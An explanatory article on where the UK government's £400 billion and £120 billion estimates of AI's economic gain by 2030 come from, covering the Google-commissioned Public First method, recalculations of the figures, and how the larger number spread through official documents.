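# The UK government's £400 billion and £120 billion estimates of AI's economic impact by 2030

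## What the minister told Parliament, and how to read the figures

British government documents contain two estimates of what artificial intelligence could add to the UK economy by 2030. The £400 billion estimate is in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a set of recommendations that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at the request of Peter Kyle, then the science secretary. The £120 billion estimate is the middle case in a calculation that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a year later. In October 2026 an opposition MP asked the government what evidence supported the £400 billion figure. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, replied that it came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned, and gave £120 billion as the government's own central estimate.

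### The question and the answer

The MP was Ben Spencer, a Conservative who has represented Runnymede and Weybridge since 2019, according to the UK Parliament page *Dr Ben Spencer*. ConservativeHome, a website that covers the party, lists him as shadow minister for AI, which makes him Narayan's opposite number.

Spencer used a written parliamentary question, a routine way to get a department to put something on record. The Civil Service blog's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021) describes the procedure. An MP or peer submits the question to the Table Office of the Commons or the Lords. If it meets the House's rules, it goes to a government department. Civil servants write a reply, usually within three to ten working days, and the question and reply appear online. MPs tabled more than 300 such questions per sitting day in the 2019–21 Parliament.

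On 9 October 2026, Spencer asked the business secretary what the "evidential basis" was for the action plan's statement about £400 billion, and whether the government would publish the underlying analysis (question 32092). Narayan answered on 26 October, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his answer in full. He wrote that the £400 billion came from a report by the consultancy Public First for Google, which estimated that generative AI tools (those that produce text, images or code) could create over £400 billion in value for the UK economy by 2030. The analysis was already public.

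Narayan then gave more information than Spencer had asked for. He said the government had "since made a more recent assessment", which estimated that wider use of AI and investment in data could raise UK productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. He called these estimates "hugely uncertain" and said they were equivalent to £55–140 billion of extra gross value added in 2030. He ended by putting "the central adoption estimate" at £120 billion.

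By October, Narayan had been minister for AI for three months. *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, the government's biography page, dates the appointment to 20 July 2026 and describes it as a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Of the two departments, the business department, under Jonathan Reynolds, answered Spencer. Narayan attends Cabinet, as *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) notes, and is the first AI minister to do so, according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*. The same reshuffle abolished DSIT, which had published the £120 billion calculation while Narayan was a junior minister there.

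Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that Narayan's answer did not withdraw the £400 billion figure. Nor did Narayan explain why the government's own assessment came to less than a third of that. The word "since" can be read to mean that the new estimate replaces the old one, but Narayan did not write that it does, or that ministers would stop using the larger figure. Press reports in early November made the gain sound more certain. On 6 November, Stan wrote that the government "now expects" a gain of £55–140 billion, whereas Narayan had written only that AI "could" bring one.

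The figures in the October answer had already been published. On 28 January 2026, DSIT set out the range and its working in *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer about a training programme. The *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI adoption plans* used the same range while Liz Kendall was still science secretary. Google had been publicising the £400 billion as a finding of its own report since July 2023. The October answer added a minister's statement to Parliament of where the larger figure came from, alongside a much lower government estimate.

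### Value added, GDP and productivity

The government's estimate is in gross value added (GVA), the value of what an economy produces minus the inputs used up in producing it. A bakery's GVA is its sales minus what it paid for inputs such as flour and electricity, and its wages and profits come out of what remains. *Economic Estimates* (2025), a government statistical report, relates GVA to the more familiar gross domestic product (GDP), which equals GVA plus taxes on products minus subsidies on products. In the UK, GDP is larger than GVA because VAT and similar taxes bring in far more than the subsidies cost.

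It is harder to tell what the £400 billion measures. Clifford's plan describes AI adoption growing "the UK economy" by that amount, while Narayan's answer refers to "value for the UK economy". Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK*, the company's post about the 2023 report, refers to "economic value" that AI could create "under the right conditions", a condition the plan's sentence omits. Value in this loose sense can include things that GVA leaves out, such as the benefit a household gets from a free app. The £400 billion and the £120 billion may therefore measure different things, regardless of any disagreement about how much AI will do.

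The range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points refers to labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. If growth goes from 1% to 2%, it has risen by one percentage point, although the rate has doubled. Labour productivity can rise just because firms buy more equipment for each worker. Total factor productivity covers only the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Some studies of AI estimate total factor productivity and then convert the result into labour productivity, so two forecasts of "productivity growth" may not be directly comparable.

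### From a growth rate to a sum of money

A made-up example shows how a change in growth turns into billions of pounds. Suppose an economy produces £1,000 billion a year and forecasters expect it to grow by 1% a year. That forecast is the baseline for measuring AI's extra output. Now suppose AI raises growth to 2% for three years.

| Year | Baseline output | Output with AI | Extra output in that year |
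|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,010bn | £1,020bn | £10bn |
| 2 | £1,020bn | £1,040bn | £20bn |
| 3 | £1,030bn | £1,061bn | £31bn |

The level effect is the amount by which the economy in year 3 is larger than it would otherwise have been, which is £31 billion, or about 3%. The cumulative effect, which adds up the extra output of all three years, is £61 billion. Both figures correctly describe the same boost, but the cumulative one is about twice as large and grows with every year a forecaster chooses to count. If growth drops back to 1% in year 4, the level effect remains, and the economy stays about 3% above the baseline from then on.

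Narayan's £55–140 billion is a level effect, meaning the gain in a single year, since he wrote of GVA "in 2030". The £400 billion comes with the phrase "by 2030", which could mean either a level or a running total. A later policy paper, Google's *UK AI Opportunity Agenda*, makes a level much more likely, because it equates the £400 billion with 2.6% annualised GDP growth. UK GVA was £2,568 billion in 2024, and six years of growth at 2.6% would add roughly £430 billion to the annual figure by 2030. If the £400 billion were the total of six years' gains, growth of about 0.7% a year would be enough.

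### How large the two figures are

DSIT's explainer gives a 2030 baseline of about £2,840 billion. This is the 2024 GVA of £2,568 billion plus the growth of about 10.6% that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, expected by 2030. £120 billion is about 4% of that baseline, and £400 billion is about 14%. The government's range of £55 billion to £140 billion is roughly 2% to 5%.

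The baseline itself grows by only about £270 billion between 2024 and 2030. An extra £400 billion of GVA would thus be more than all the growth that the forecasters expected from every cause over those six years. To reach it, the economy would have to grow at nearly 4% a year, where the baseline has 1.7%. An extra £120 billion would require about 2.4% a year, which is still a marked acceleration. (A baseline can also contain some AI already. If the forecasters had allowed for it, an estimate of AI's whole effect placed on top would count part of the gain twice.)

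Narayan's two ranges also do not follow from each other as he worded them. *AI Skills Boost* attributes the 0.4 to 1.3 points to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic research, and describes them as an addition to *annual* productivity growth "over the next decade". Narayan did not mention the OECD, the period or the word "annual". The range gives £11–37 billion in 2030 if read as a one-off gain, but roughly £70–230 billion if applied in full every year from 2024.

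DSIT reached £55–140 billion by assuming that the gain builds up slowly as more firms adopt AI, with less than half of the ten-year total in place by 2030. It then applied the resulting percentage to the forecast for GVA. This assumes that total hours worked stay the same, since otherwise higher output per hour would not raise total output by the same proportion.

The government's estimate therefore depends heavily on the adoption rate, the share of firms (or in some studies workers) that use AI. Adoption differs from task exposure, which is the share of work tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. An accountancy firm where nobody has yet used AI may have high exposure but no adoption. The distinction matters more for earlier years. Many economists regard AI as a general purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads through most of the economy over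 many years, and 2030 may well fall in the middle of that spread.

DSIT's range runs from £55 billion to £140 billion because it modelled slow, medium and rapid adoption. The medium case came to £117 billion, which the answer rounds to £120 billion and presents as the central estimate, meaning the main case. This is well above the midpoint of the range, £97.5 billion. DSIT attached no probabilities to the three cases and assumed no significant improvement in what AI can do, so the range is not a margin of error, and the true figure could fall above or below it.

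But faster adoption alone would not close the gap with the £400 billion. In DSIT's rapid case, AI raises productivity by 13.5% over the ten years to 2034. Even if all that gain arrived four years early, the extra GVA in 2030 would be about £383 billion.

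## The 2023 report for Google that produced £400 billion

The £400 billion estimate first appeared in July 2023, in Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*. Google had asked the consultancy to measure what its products and innovations do for British families, workers and businesses. Most of the report therefore deals with products that already existed, such as Search, Maps and Android, which Public First estimated supported £118 billion of economic activity in 2023. The report spends only a few sentences on what AI might do for the whole economy by 2030, and describes the method behind that estimate in six bullet points at the back.

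### Google's part in the report

Public First disclosed that Google had commissioned the report, and said Google had supplied no additional data and endorsed none of the estimates. Public First lists no Google data in its method for the AI figure. But the £118 billion depends partly on Google's estimates, because Public First multiplied advertising revenue by eight to get the benefit to businesses. That multiplier includes Google's estimate that a click on an ordinary search result is worth about 70% as much as a click on an advert.

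The statement about endorsement is harder to reconcile with the report's foreword, in which Debbie Weinstein, who then ran Google in the UK and Ireland, called the £400 billion "not just a big number" but "an untapped potential" for every sector and industry. Google also publicised the figure, adding a proviso about "the right conditions" that Public First's own sentences lack.

The same document contains Google's requests to the government, right after the main passage on the £400 billion. Google wanted a National Skills Service to accredit short training courses, public research spending that consistently exceeded the OECD average by 2030, and a UK Research Cloud to give researchers more computing power. It also wanted regulators to carry out "Innovation Impact Assessments", so that they would weigh the benefits of new technology when making rules. Google sells cloud computing and is regulated,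 so it had a commercial interest in some of these requests, and a large estimate of AI's benefits strengthened the case for them. This interest is a reason to check the estimate closely, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is wrong.

Public First was also inconsistent about which technology it was measuring. It attributed the £400 billion to generative AI tools in the summary but to "AI" in the main text, although its method covers only generative AI. It gave separate estimates for driverless cars (over £13 billion) and for technology that helps disabled people into work (over £30 billion a year), without explaining whether the £400 billion includes them.

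### From work tasks to a national total

Public First started from O*NET, a US database that breaks some 800 occupations down into about 17,000 tasks. For each task, Public First used a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to estimate how likely it was that AI could at least halve the time needed. It then weighted the tasks by their importance, frequency and relevance to the occupation, which O*NET also records.

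This gave the share of each occupation's work that AI could automate. Public First combined the occupations into broader groups according to their shares of US employment and wages, and used its own conversion table to match US occupations with UK ones. It assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect, as earlier general purpose technologies had.

An invented job, that of a lettings assistant, shows how the steps fit together. All the numbers are made up.

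| Task | Weight in the job | Likelihood that AI halves the time | Weight × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing adverts and letters | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Updating records | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Answering tenants' calls | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Showing flats | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole job | 100% | | 40% |

By this reckoning, AI could speed up 40% of the job. If it halves the time for that part, the assistant saves 20% of the working week. If all lettings assistants together earn £3 billion a year, the time saved is worth £600 million. Doing the same for every occupation and adding up the results gives a national total, part of which is realised by 2030.

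Public First's bullet points are too brief to show whether it calculated the saving this way. It may instead have counted a task in full once the likelihood passed some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the first two tasks count in full and AI speeds up half of the job, which raises the saving to £750 million. Public First may also have treated an automated task as taking no time, although the ratings are only about halving the time. That would double the saving, to £1.2 billion without the threshold or £1.5 billion with it. The same ratings can therefore produce savings that differ by a factor of 2.5.

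The weights are also a weakness, because they are based on how important a task is, not how long it takes. Checking a gas certificate may be one of a lettings assistant's most important tasks and still take five minutes.

The ratings are a language model's judgements, and Public First did not report testing them against real work. Elsewhere, the report cites a few experiments. In one, AI raised programmers' productivity by 55%. In another, it helped customer support agents resolve cases 14% faster, which is far short of halving the time. The ratings could also be too low, because they date from 2023 and AI has become far more capable since. A new round might well find more tasks that AI could speed up.

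Building an estimate up from tasks is a common approach, which the OECD study behind the government's own range also uses. Public First built the £400 billion from work tasks and wages, so this "value" is closer to GVA than to the benefit people get from free apps. The report measures that benefit separately, by asking users how much money they would accept to give up Google Search for a month.

### What the published method leaves out

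The report is public, as Narayan told Parliament, but nobody could recalculate the £400 billion from it. Public First did not name the language model, and its description of the method leaves out the instructions it gave the model, the model's ratings and the table for converting US jobs into UK ones.

It also did not explain how it converted saved labour into extra output, a step that can greatly change the result. Suppose AI makes workers 10% more productive in a £2.4 trillion economy. If firms expand their buildings and equipment in proportion, output can rise by the full 10%, or £240 billion. If buildings and equipment stay the same, and wages make up 60% of national income, the standard calculation gives a rise of only about 6%, or £145 billion.

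The pace of adoption matters even more. If an effect takes 10 to 20 years from 2023 and builds up at a constant rate, between 35% and 70% of it has arrived by 2030. Public First gave a single figure for 2030 and did not state what share of the full effect it represents. If £400 billion is 70% of the full effect, AI eventually adds about £570 billion a year. If it is 35%, AI eventually adds more than £1.1 trillion a year, which is over two-fifths of the UK's GVA in 2024.

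The £400 billion estimate also leaves out job losses. The trade press noticed this at the time, in articles including Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) and IET's *AI could boost the British economy by £400bn by 2030, Google says*. A lettings agency whose assistants save a fifth of their time can let more flats or employ fewer assistants. If it employs fewer, national output rises only if those who leave find other productive work, and the method doesn't account for those who don't. In Information Age's *Google predicts £400bn AI boost for UK economy*, Google's Weinstein accepted that "clearly there will be some jobs that will be lost", and predicted that new ones would appear.

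The method also does not deduct what firms would pay for AI. A British firm's subscription to an American AI service is an input cost, so it reduces the firm's GVA. The deduction might be small compared with £400 billion, but an estimate of net gain should include it.

### Checking the growth rate and the tax revenue

Public First said the £400 billion was equivalent to growth of 2.6% a year and enough to create £200 billion of extra revenue for public services. Readers can use both comparisons to test the main figure.

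Public First did not give the starting figure or the number of years behind its £400 billion estimate. At 2.6% a year, an economy grows by 16.6% in six years and by 19.7% in seven. That growth equals £400 billion if the economy starts at about £2.40 trillion and grows for six years, or starts at about £2.03 trillion and grows for seven. Six years fits better because £2.40 trillion is closer to the UK's actual GVA, but 2030 was seven years away when the report came out.

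The calculation also works only if AI adds the whole 2.6% on top of any growth that would have happened anyway. Readers could easily miss this, especially since Public First wrote that the gain would turn around the "recent growth stagnation", which sounds like a reference to total growth. If 2.6% were the total, AI's contribution would be far smaller, because growth of 2.6% a year from 2024 would leave GVA in 2030 only about £155 billion above the baseline that DSIT later used.

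The revenue figure looks too high. It depends on the state receiving half of the extra output, whereas UK taxes take a little over a third of national income. At that rate, £400 billion of extra output would bring in roughly £145 billion in tax. Some taxes take a larger share as incomes rise, so the extra output could be taxed at more than the average rate, but Public First did not make that argument.

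Public First's own report also implies a lower rate for the share of extra GDP that goes to public services. Shortly before the passage on AI, Public First calculated that the UK economy would be over 16% larger if growth in the previous fifteen years had matched the fifteen years before, and valued this at over £150 billion for public services. In an economy of £2.4 trillion, 16% is £384 billion, so public services would get about 39% of it. Yet for AI, Public First estimated that a gain of almost the same size, £400 billion, would produce £200 billion for public services, or 50%.

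The £400 billion is also much larger than the report's estimate of time saved would imply. Public First calculated that generative AI tools could save the average worker over 100 hours a year. It also valued the 17 million hours a week that Google Search and Workspace save at £35 billion a year, or about £40 an hour. At that rate, 30 million workers each saving 100 hours would be worth £120 billion. (The match with the government's central estimate is a coincidence.) Public First did not explain where the other £280 billion would come from. Some of it could come from new products, or from larger time savings later in the decade, since the report doesn't say which year the 100 hours applies to.

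### What a slower roll-out does to the estimate

Public First later adapted its model for Microsoft, which commissioned *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*. The report estimates a gain of £550 billion in 2035. Public First credited this gain to AI and cloud computing together in one place, and to AI alone in another.

The method is better documented than the one from 2023. Public First named the language model, GPT-4, and followed an approach published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. It asked GPT-4 to reason through why AI might or might not save time on a task before answering. It weighted the results by UK wages instead of American ones and accounted for labour's share of UK national income. It also described adoption as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, beginning in 2022 and lasting about 20 years.

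In the same report, Public First estimated that if AI took five years longer to spread, the gain in 2035 would shrink by over £150 billion, or more than a quarter.

Public First did not publish the exact curve, but a standard logistic curve reproduces this result. The share of the full effect that has arrived after t years is 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where m is the halfway point and k sets the steepness. If the share is 2.5% in 2022 and 97.5% twenty years later, m is 10 and k is about 0.37. Stretching the curve to 25 years gives the slower case.

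| Length of roll-out | Share of full effect in 2030 | Gain in 2030 | Share of full effect in 2035 | Gain in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 32% | £238bn | 75% | £550bn |
| 25 years | 21% | £155bn | 54% | £393bn |

The delay costs £157 billion in 2035, in line with Public First's figure. It reduces the 2030 gain by a larger proportion, about 35%, because adoption is still at an early stage then.

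On this curve the gain in 2030 is about £240 billion, even without any delay. If the share in 2022 was only 1%, it is about £200 billion. The model for Microsoft, which the same firm built with much the same method, therefore implies little more than half of the £400 billion for 2030. The 2023 calculation must have been based on faster adoption, a larger effect once adoption is complete, or both. If some of the £550 billion comes from cloud computing, the gain from AI is even smaller.

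Public First did address jobs in the Microsoft report, where it found that AI could automate most of the tasks in fewer than 4% of occupations and concluded that people's fears about unemployment were overstated. This is weak evidence, because an employer can cut staff without automating most of a job. For example, if AI saves each of five lettings assistants a fifth of their time, four of them can do the same amount of work.

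Public First's estimates for the public sector differ by even more. It estimated for Microsoft that using AI for routine tasks and administration would save over £12 billion by 2030. *Generative AI could save UK's public sector up to £38 billion*, its study for Google Cloud, puts the savings at up to £38 billion a year by 2030. "Up to" signals a best case, and the two studies may not cover the same uses of AI, but the threefold gap still suggests that the estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

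### How the claim changed after 2023

Google and Public First presented the £400 billion more cautiously in *AI Works* (2025), a report on a scheme that gave teachers, trade union members and small-business workers a few hours of AI training. The report describes the 2023 result as £400 billion in "annual economic growth by 2030". The word "annual" is further evidence that the figure means the gain in a single year.

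The new qualification was that up to half of the gain depended on workers adopting AI and using it productively. Rachel Wolf, a founding partner of Public First, wrote in the foreword that earlier waves of technology had shown that "uptake isn't guaranteed". At that point only 34% of UK workers used generative AI at work. In *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, the firm's summary of the findings, Stanton (2025) also wrote that AI could add "up to" £400 billion, whereas the 2023 wording was "over" £400 billion.

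It is not obvious why only half of the gain should depend on adoption, since every pound in the 2023 method comes from AI speeding up workers' tasks, which requires workers to use it. Google and Public First credited the split to "subsequent analysis". One possible explanation comes from Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*, which reports Google's position that the UK will get only half of the £400 billion if it does not close the gap in adoption. On that reading, the UK would gain £200 billion if some groups of workers continue to lag behind and £400 billion if they catch up.

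Google also cited the training scheme in support of the earlier modelling. *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* (Weinstein, 2025) reported that participants were saving over 122 hours a year, more than the 100 hours Public First had modelled. The 122 hours are the participants' own estimates three months after the training, from surveys of about 100 people in each of the three groups. People can misjudge how much time they save, and the time may not turn into extra output. The result lends some support to the 100 hours, at least for people who have had training, but 100 hours per worker accounts for less than a third of the £400 billion, as the sums above show.

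Public First's more recent work for Google in Asia fills some of the gaps in the 2023 method. Its *Korea Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026) replaces the 17,000 tasks with 51 broader types of work activity and uses Korean wages and employment throughout. Public First stated that it held capital intensity constant, which assumes that equipment keeps pace with the gain, and converted the result into GVA. It called the result the "total possible" improvement in labour productivity, which is an upper limit and does not show how much of the improvement will happen or when.

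In the Korean note, Public First separately calculated the return on AI investment, letting adoption rise over time in line with observed data and subtracting what firms spend on AI. The 2023 UK method lacked both adjustments, which are two of its main omissions, but the Korean note does not list either for its headline estimate. Public First's *Methodology Note* (2026) for Hong Kong describes the return on investment in the same terms.

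Another Public First report for Google, on the Philippines, gives a base year, which the UK report does not. It put the potential gain at 7% of the country's GVA in 2024, according to InsiderPH's *AI adoption in PH could unlock ₱1.8 trillion in economic gains*. On the same basis, £400 billion is about 16% of UK GVA. Some difference is to be expected because the UK has more office work of the kind that generative AI can speed up, but the UK report doesn't give enough detail about its calculation to tell how much of the gap this explains.

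Public First's successor to the UK report, *Google’s Economic Impact in the UK* (2026), updates the estimated value of Google's products from £118 billion to £140 billion, but leaves out the £400 billion figure and makes no new forecast of AI's effect on GDP. It focuses on how people use AI, and reports that 73% of workers now use it at work at least monthly. In Google's post about the research, *Unlocking Britain’s next era of productivity*, Alessi (2026) compares this with 34% a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey asked about generative AI in particular, and the two questions may have differed in other ways.

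Public First no longer regarded the number of users as the main obstacle. It classed only 15% of adults as advanced users, who reported saving 7.7 hours a week, compared with 3.7 for regular users and 2.7 for occasional ones. The average across all adults, including the 10% who do not use AI, is about 3.5 hours a week, or some 185 hours a year. That is well above the 100 hours modelled in 2023, but it includes time people save on personal tasks, such as planning a holiday or fixing a boiler, most of which adds nothing to GVA.

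## How £400 billion moved through government documents

In September 2024, fourteen months after Public First's report came out, Google presented the £400 billion figure to the new Labour government in a policy paper, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*. The paper has the same title as Public First's report for Microsoft, but it lists Google's own requests to ministers. In the foreword, Weinstein still put the potential gain from "AI-powered innovation" at more than £400 billion by 2030, and added that the benefits would "not come automatically". Google repeated its 2023 requests for a National Skills Service and a research cloud, and also asked for better conditions for building data centres and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

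Weinstein's warning replaced Google's 2023 proviso about "the right conditions". Stan attributes that proviso to the report, but Google added it, so anyone who later cited the report itself wasn't omitting a proviso from it.

Kyle asked Clifford for the plan in July 2024, and Google's paper came out while Clifford was working on it. Google welcomed the project as something that could support investment in AI infrastructure. Clifford cited the 2023 report directly, so none of this shows that he took the figure from Google's paper.

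### The action plan's sentence and its footnote

The government published Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. At the start of section 2.4, on getting private firms to use AI, Clifford wrote that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". He then recommended using the new Industrial Strategy to support adoption, appointing "AI Sector Champions" to draw up adoption plans for key industries, and spreading adoption to every part of the country. The £400 billion figure does not appear in Kyle's foreword or in Clifford's opening pages.

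Public First estimated that generative AI tools could create "over" £400 billion in value. Clifford's sentence attributes the gain to AI adoption of any kind, drops the word "over", and describes the value as growth in the economy. He also wrote that the gain would come from "enhancing innovation and productivity in the workplace". Public First's method counts time saved on existing tasks, which is a productivity gain, and does not measure innovation.

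Clifford left out the comparison with growth of 2.6% a year, which Google had kept in its paper. This made it harder for readers to tell that the £400 billion was a single year's gain. Skills England and Narayan also left it out when they used the figure later.

The footnote to Clifford's sentence credits Public First, gives the title as "Google's Impact in the UK 2023" and wrongly dates the report to 2024. The report came out in July 2023, so the estimate was already a year and a half old when the plan appeared. The footnote also gives an access date of 15 October 2024. Six other footnotes have the same access date, so it is probably the day somebody checked the links rather than the day Clifford found the figure.

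This was a fairly good reference by the plan's standards, because it gave readers who wanted to check the £400 billion a report to look for. Clifford also claimed that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time, but his only source was "Business leader interviews, August 2024".

The plan's official status was ambiguous, which made it easier for later writers to treat the £400 billion as the government's own figure. The government's website classes the plan as an independent report, and Clifford wrote parts of it in the first person. But Kyle formally laid it before both Houses of Parliament as a command paper. When a Conservative MP mocked the plan's jargon on launch day, Kyle replied that it was "not Labour's report but Matt Clifford's report". The government accepted all 50 recommendations, but this did not commit ministers to the £400 billion figure, which Clifford had used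 to argue for some of them.

### What ministers and peers said about it

In Parliament, ministers used other figures for AI's economic potential. In November 2024, answering the Labour MP Samantha Niblett, the government valued the UK's AI sector at £72.3 billion and cited forecasts that it could be worth over £800 billion by 2035, according to UK Parliament. Those figures measure the AI industry itself, not how much more an accountancy firm or a hospital would produce by using AI.

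Kyle did not mention the £400 billion when he presented the plan to the Commons on 13 January 2025, and neither did any of the 38 MPs who questioned him, according to the official record republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025). He talked mostly about investment, including £14 billion that companies had committed that week. The government's announcement of the plan used a different forecast, £47 billion a year, which drew on work by the International Monetary Fund.

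Kyle's only productivity estimate came from the Office for Budget Responsibility. He told MPs that if all businesses fully embraced digital technology, it would "add 0.5% to productivity" and give the Treasury £27 billion of headroom. Those two figures are consistent only if he meant half a percentage point a year. A single 0.5% rise would add about £13 billion to output, less than half the headroom. Half a point a year for five years would raise output by about 2.5%, or £65 billion, and the tax on that would be roughly £23 billion, close to Kyle's £27 billion. On that reading, his estimate for all digital technology was less than a fifth of the 2.6% a year that Public First had attributed to generative AI alone.

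Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, seems to have been the first to ask in Parliament where the £400 billion came from. He did so two weeks later, on 28 January 2025, during the Lords debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025). The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron had proposed amendments to protect writers and artists whose work AI companies use to train their systems. In *Amendment 44A*, his speech supporting Kidron, Holmes complained that there had been no assessment of the economic impact. He then asked the minister about the "genesis" of the £400 billion, what it was based on, and how it compared with the harm to the creative industries if the government failed to act.

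Clifford's footnote had already answered the first part of that question by naming the report, but it did not give the basis for the estimate. The report could not have settled Holmes's point about the creative industries either. He wanted to set a loss to one sector against a national gain, but Public First's £400 billion is a gross figure, with nothing subtracted for income that writers and artists might lose. Spencer's question in October 2026 covered much the same ground.

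### The "£400bn AI skills gap"

The most prominent official use of the figure was in *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, a press release about a report on AI training. Skills England, the government body that identifies which skills the English workforce lacks, published the release on 29 October 2025. The release uses the number in three ways. In the headline, £400 billion is the size of a skills gap. Just below, Skills England wrote that three new tools for employers "will help unlock up to £400bn growth potential by 2030". In the main text, it wrote that AI adoption "could boost the UK economy by up to £400 billion".

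The headline is wrong on any reading of the original estimate. The cost of a skills gap is the output firms lose because they can't find or train enough skilled people. Public First's £400 billion was an estimate of the whole gain from generative AI, including the gain from workers who already know how to use it. By 2025, Google and Public First had concluded that up to half of the gain depended on workers adopting AI and using it productively. Even on their figures, a lack of skills could put at most £200 billion at risk.

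The main text is more careful, and its use of "up to" changes the meaning of the figure. The 2023 report gave £400 billion as a minimum ("over"), Clifford's plan gave it as the expected amount if adoption went ahead, and Skills England gave it as a maximum. Public First had also switched to "up to" in 2025, so Skills England's wording matched the consultancy's newer, more cautious version. However, Skills England attributed the statement to the action plan, which did not present the figure as a maximum.

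The £400 billion also did not come from the report that Skills England was announcing. Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote that report, which draws on six workshops, a roundtable and desk research. It covers which AI skills ten sectors need and what stops people from acquiring them. Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) gives the £400 billion as background in its introduction. The summary includes a warning to interpret the results with caution because the workshops were not statistically representative, but no such warning about the £400 billion.

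In the press release, Skills England also listed Google among the companies helping to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030. It quoted Katie O'Donovan, a policy director at Google, who welcomed the new tools and said AI could bring a productivity boost "worth billions". Skills England did not disclose that Google had paid for the estimate in the headline, though it did disclose that the British Academy had supported Ameen's report and that DSIT had commissioned a forecast of jobs that involve AI.

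### Two official estimates at the same time

On 17 November 2025, nineteen days after the press release, a minister gave Parliament a much lower estimate. A peer had asked how the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for trying out AI products under relaxed rules, would affect economic growth. According to UK Parliament's record, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT, said that the OECD's estimates of extra productivity growth were equivalent to £55–140 billion of GVA in 2030. DSIT published the working behind the range more than two months later, and Narayan gave Spencer the same numbers almost a year after her answer.

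Lloyd did not mention the £400 billion, and no one had asked her about it. From November 2025, DSIT was using a range whose top end was about a third of the figure on Skills England's website, and neither body explained the difference. They had reason to compare figures, since Skills England was working with DSIT on the training programme it promoted in the same release.

The gap persisted into 2026. In an article for a business supplement that year, *Supporting UK businesses and the workforce with AI adoption*, Skills England chair Phil Smith repeated that AI adoption could boost the economy "by up to £400 billion by 2030" (Smith, 2026). He also praised the AI Skills Boost programme, which DSIT had launched in January. The government set out its central estimate of about £120 billion in DSIT's explainer about the same programme.

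Smith's article appears to be the last use of the £400 billion as a current estimate by anyone speaking for a public body. It has no exact date, but it mentions the January launch, so it was written after that. The last such use on the government's own website seems to be in the 4 November 2025 version of Skills England's summary of Ameen's report. Narayan also gave the number in his October 2026 answer, but he did so to explain where it came from.

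By the summer of 2026, DSIT had replaced the £400 billion estimate in the policy area Clifford had used it to support. His recommendations under the sentence citing £400 billion included appointing AI Sector Champions to write adoption plans. Those plans were part of a package of announcements for the government's AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026, according to *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade body techUK. DSIT's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI adoption plans* gave the potential gain as £55–140 billion.

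### Who disclosed that Google had paid

Google's role was public from the beginning. Public First stated in July 2023 that Google had commissioned the report, and the trade press attributed the £400 billion to Google that summer. In a 2024 policy paper, Google credited the estimate to "Google and Public First's" report, presenting itself as a joint author. The government documents gave less information about Google's role, as the table shows.

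| Date | Source | What the £400 billion is | Who gets the credit | States that Google paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Public First | Value that generative AI "could create" ("over" £400bn) | Public First's own estimate | Yes |
| January 2025 | *AI Opportunities Action Plan* | "Additional" growth from AI adoption | Public First, with the report's title, in a footnote | No |
| 29 October 2025 | Skills England, press release | The size of a skills gap; also a boost of "up to" £400bn | The action plan | No |
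| 4 November 2025 (updated) | Skills England, report summary | A boost of "up to" £400bn | The action plan and Public First, with the report's title | No |
| 2026 | Smith | A boost of "up to" £400bn | The action plan, with DSIT as its author | No |
| 26 October 2026 | Narayan, in UK Parliament | Value that generative AI "could create" ("over" £400bn) | Public First | Yes |

Clifford's footnote and Skills England's summary both give the report's title, which includes the word "Google". Readers who relied on the government documents alone could tell what the report was about, but they had no way to know who paid for it, because universities, regulators and campaign groups also publish studies of Google's impact without taking money from the company. A suspicious reader might have guessed, and anyone who opened the report could have found out.

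The attribution also became less precise as successive documents repeated the figure. Clifford credited a consultancy's report. Skills England's press release credited Clifford's plan without mentioning the report, and Smith's reference listed the science department, DSIT, as the plan's author. A reader of Smith's article would reasonably have thought the £400 billion was DSIT's estimate, but DSIT had by then published a different one.

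Narayan's answer came 21 months after the action plan. He named the report's funder, producer and year, and returned to its original wording, which referred to generative AI tools, "over" £400 billion and "value" instead of growth. Clifford's sentence in the plan had made a slightly different claim. Whether Clifford or Skills England should have disclosed Google's funding earlier depends on the official standards for quoting research.

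Narayan did not credit the OECD as the source of the lower range, although Lloyd in 2025 and DSIT's interim response in 2026 had both done so.

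## The IMF-based figure of £47 billion a year

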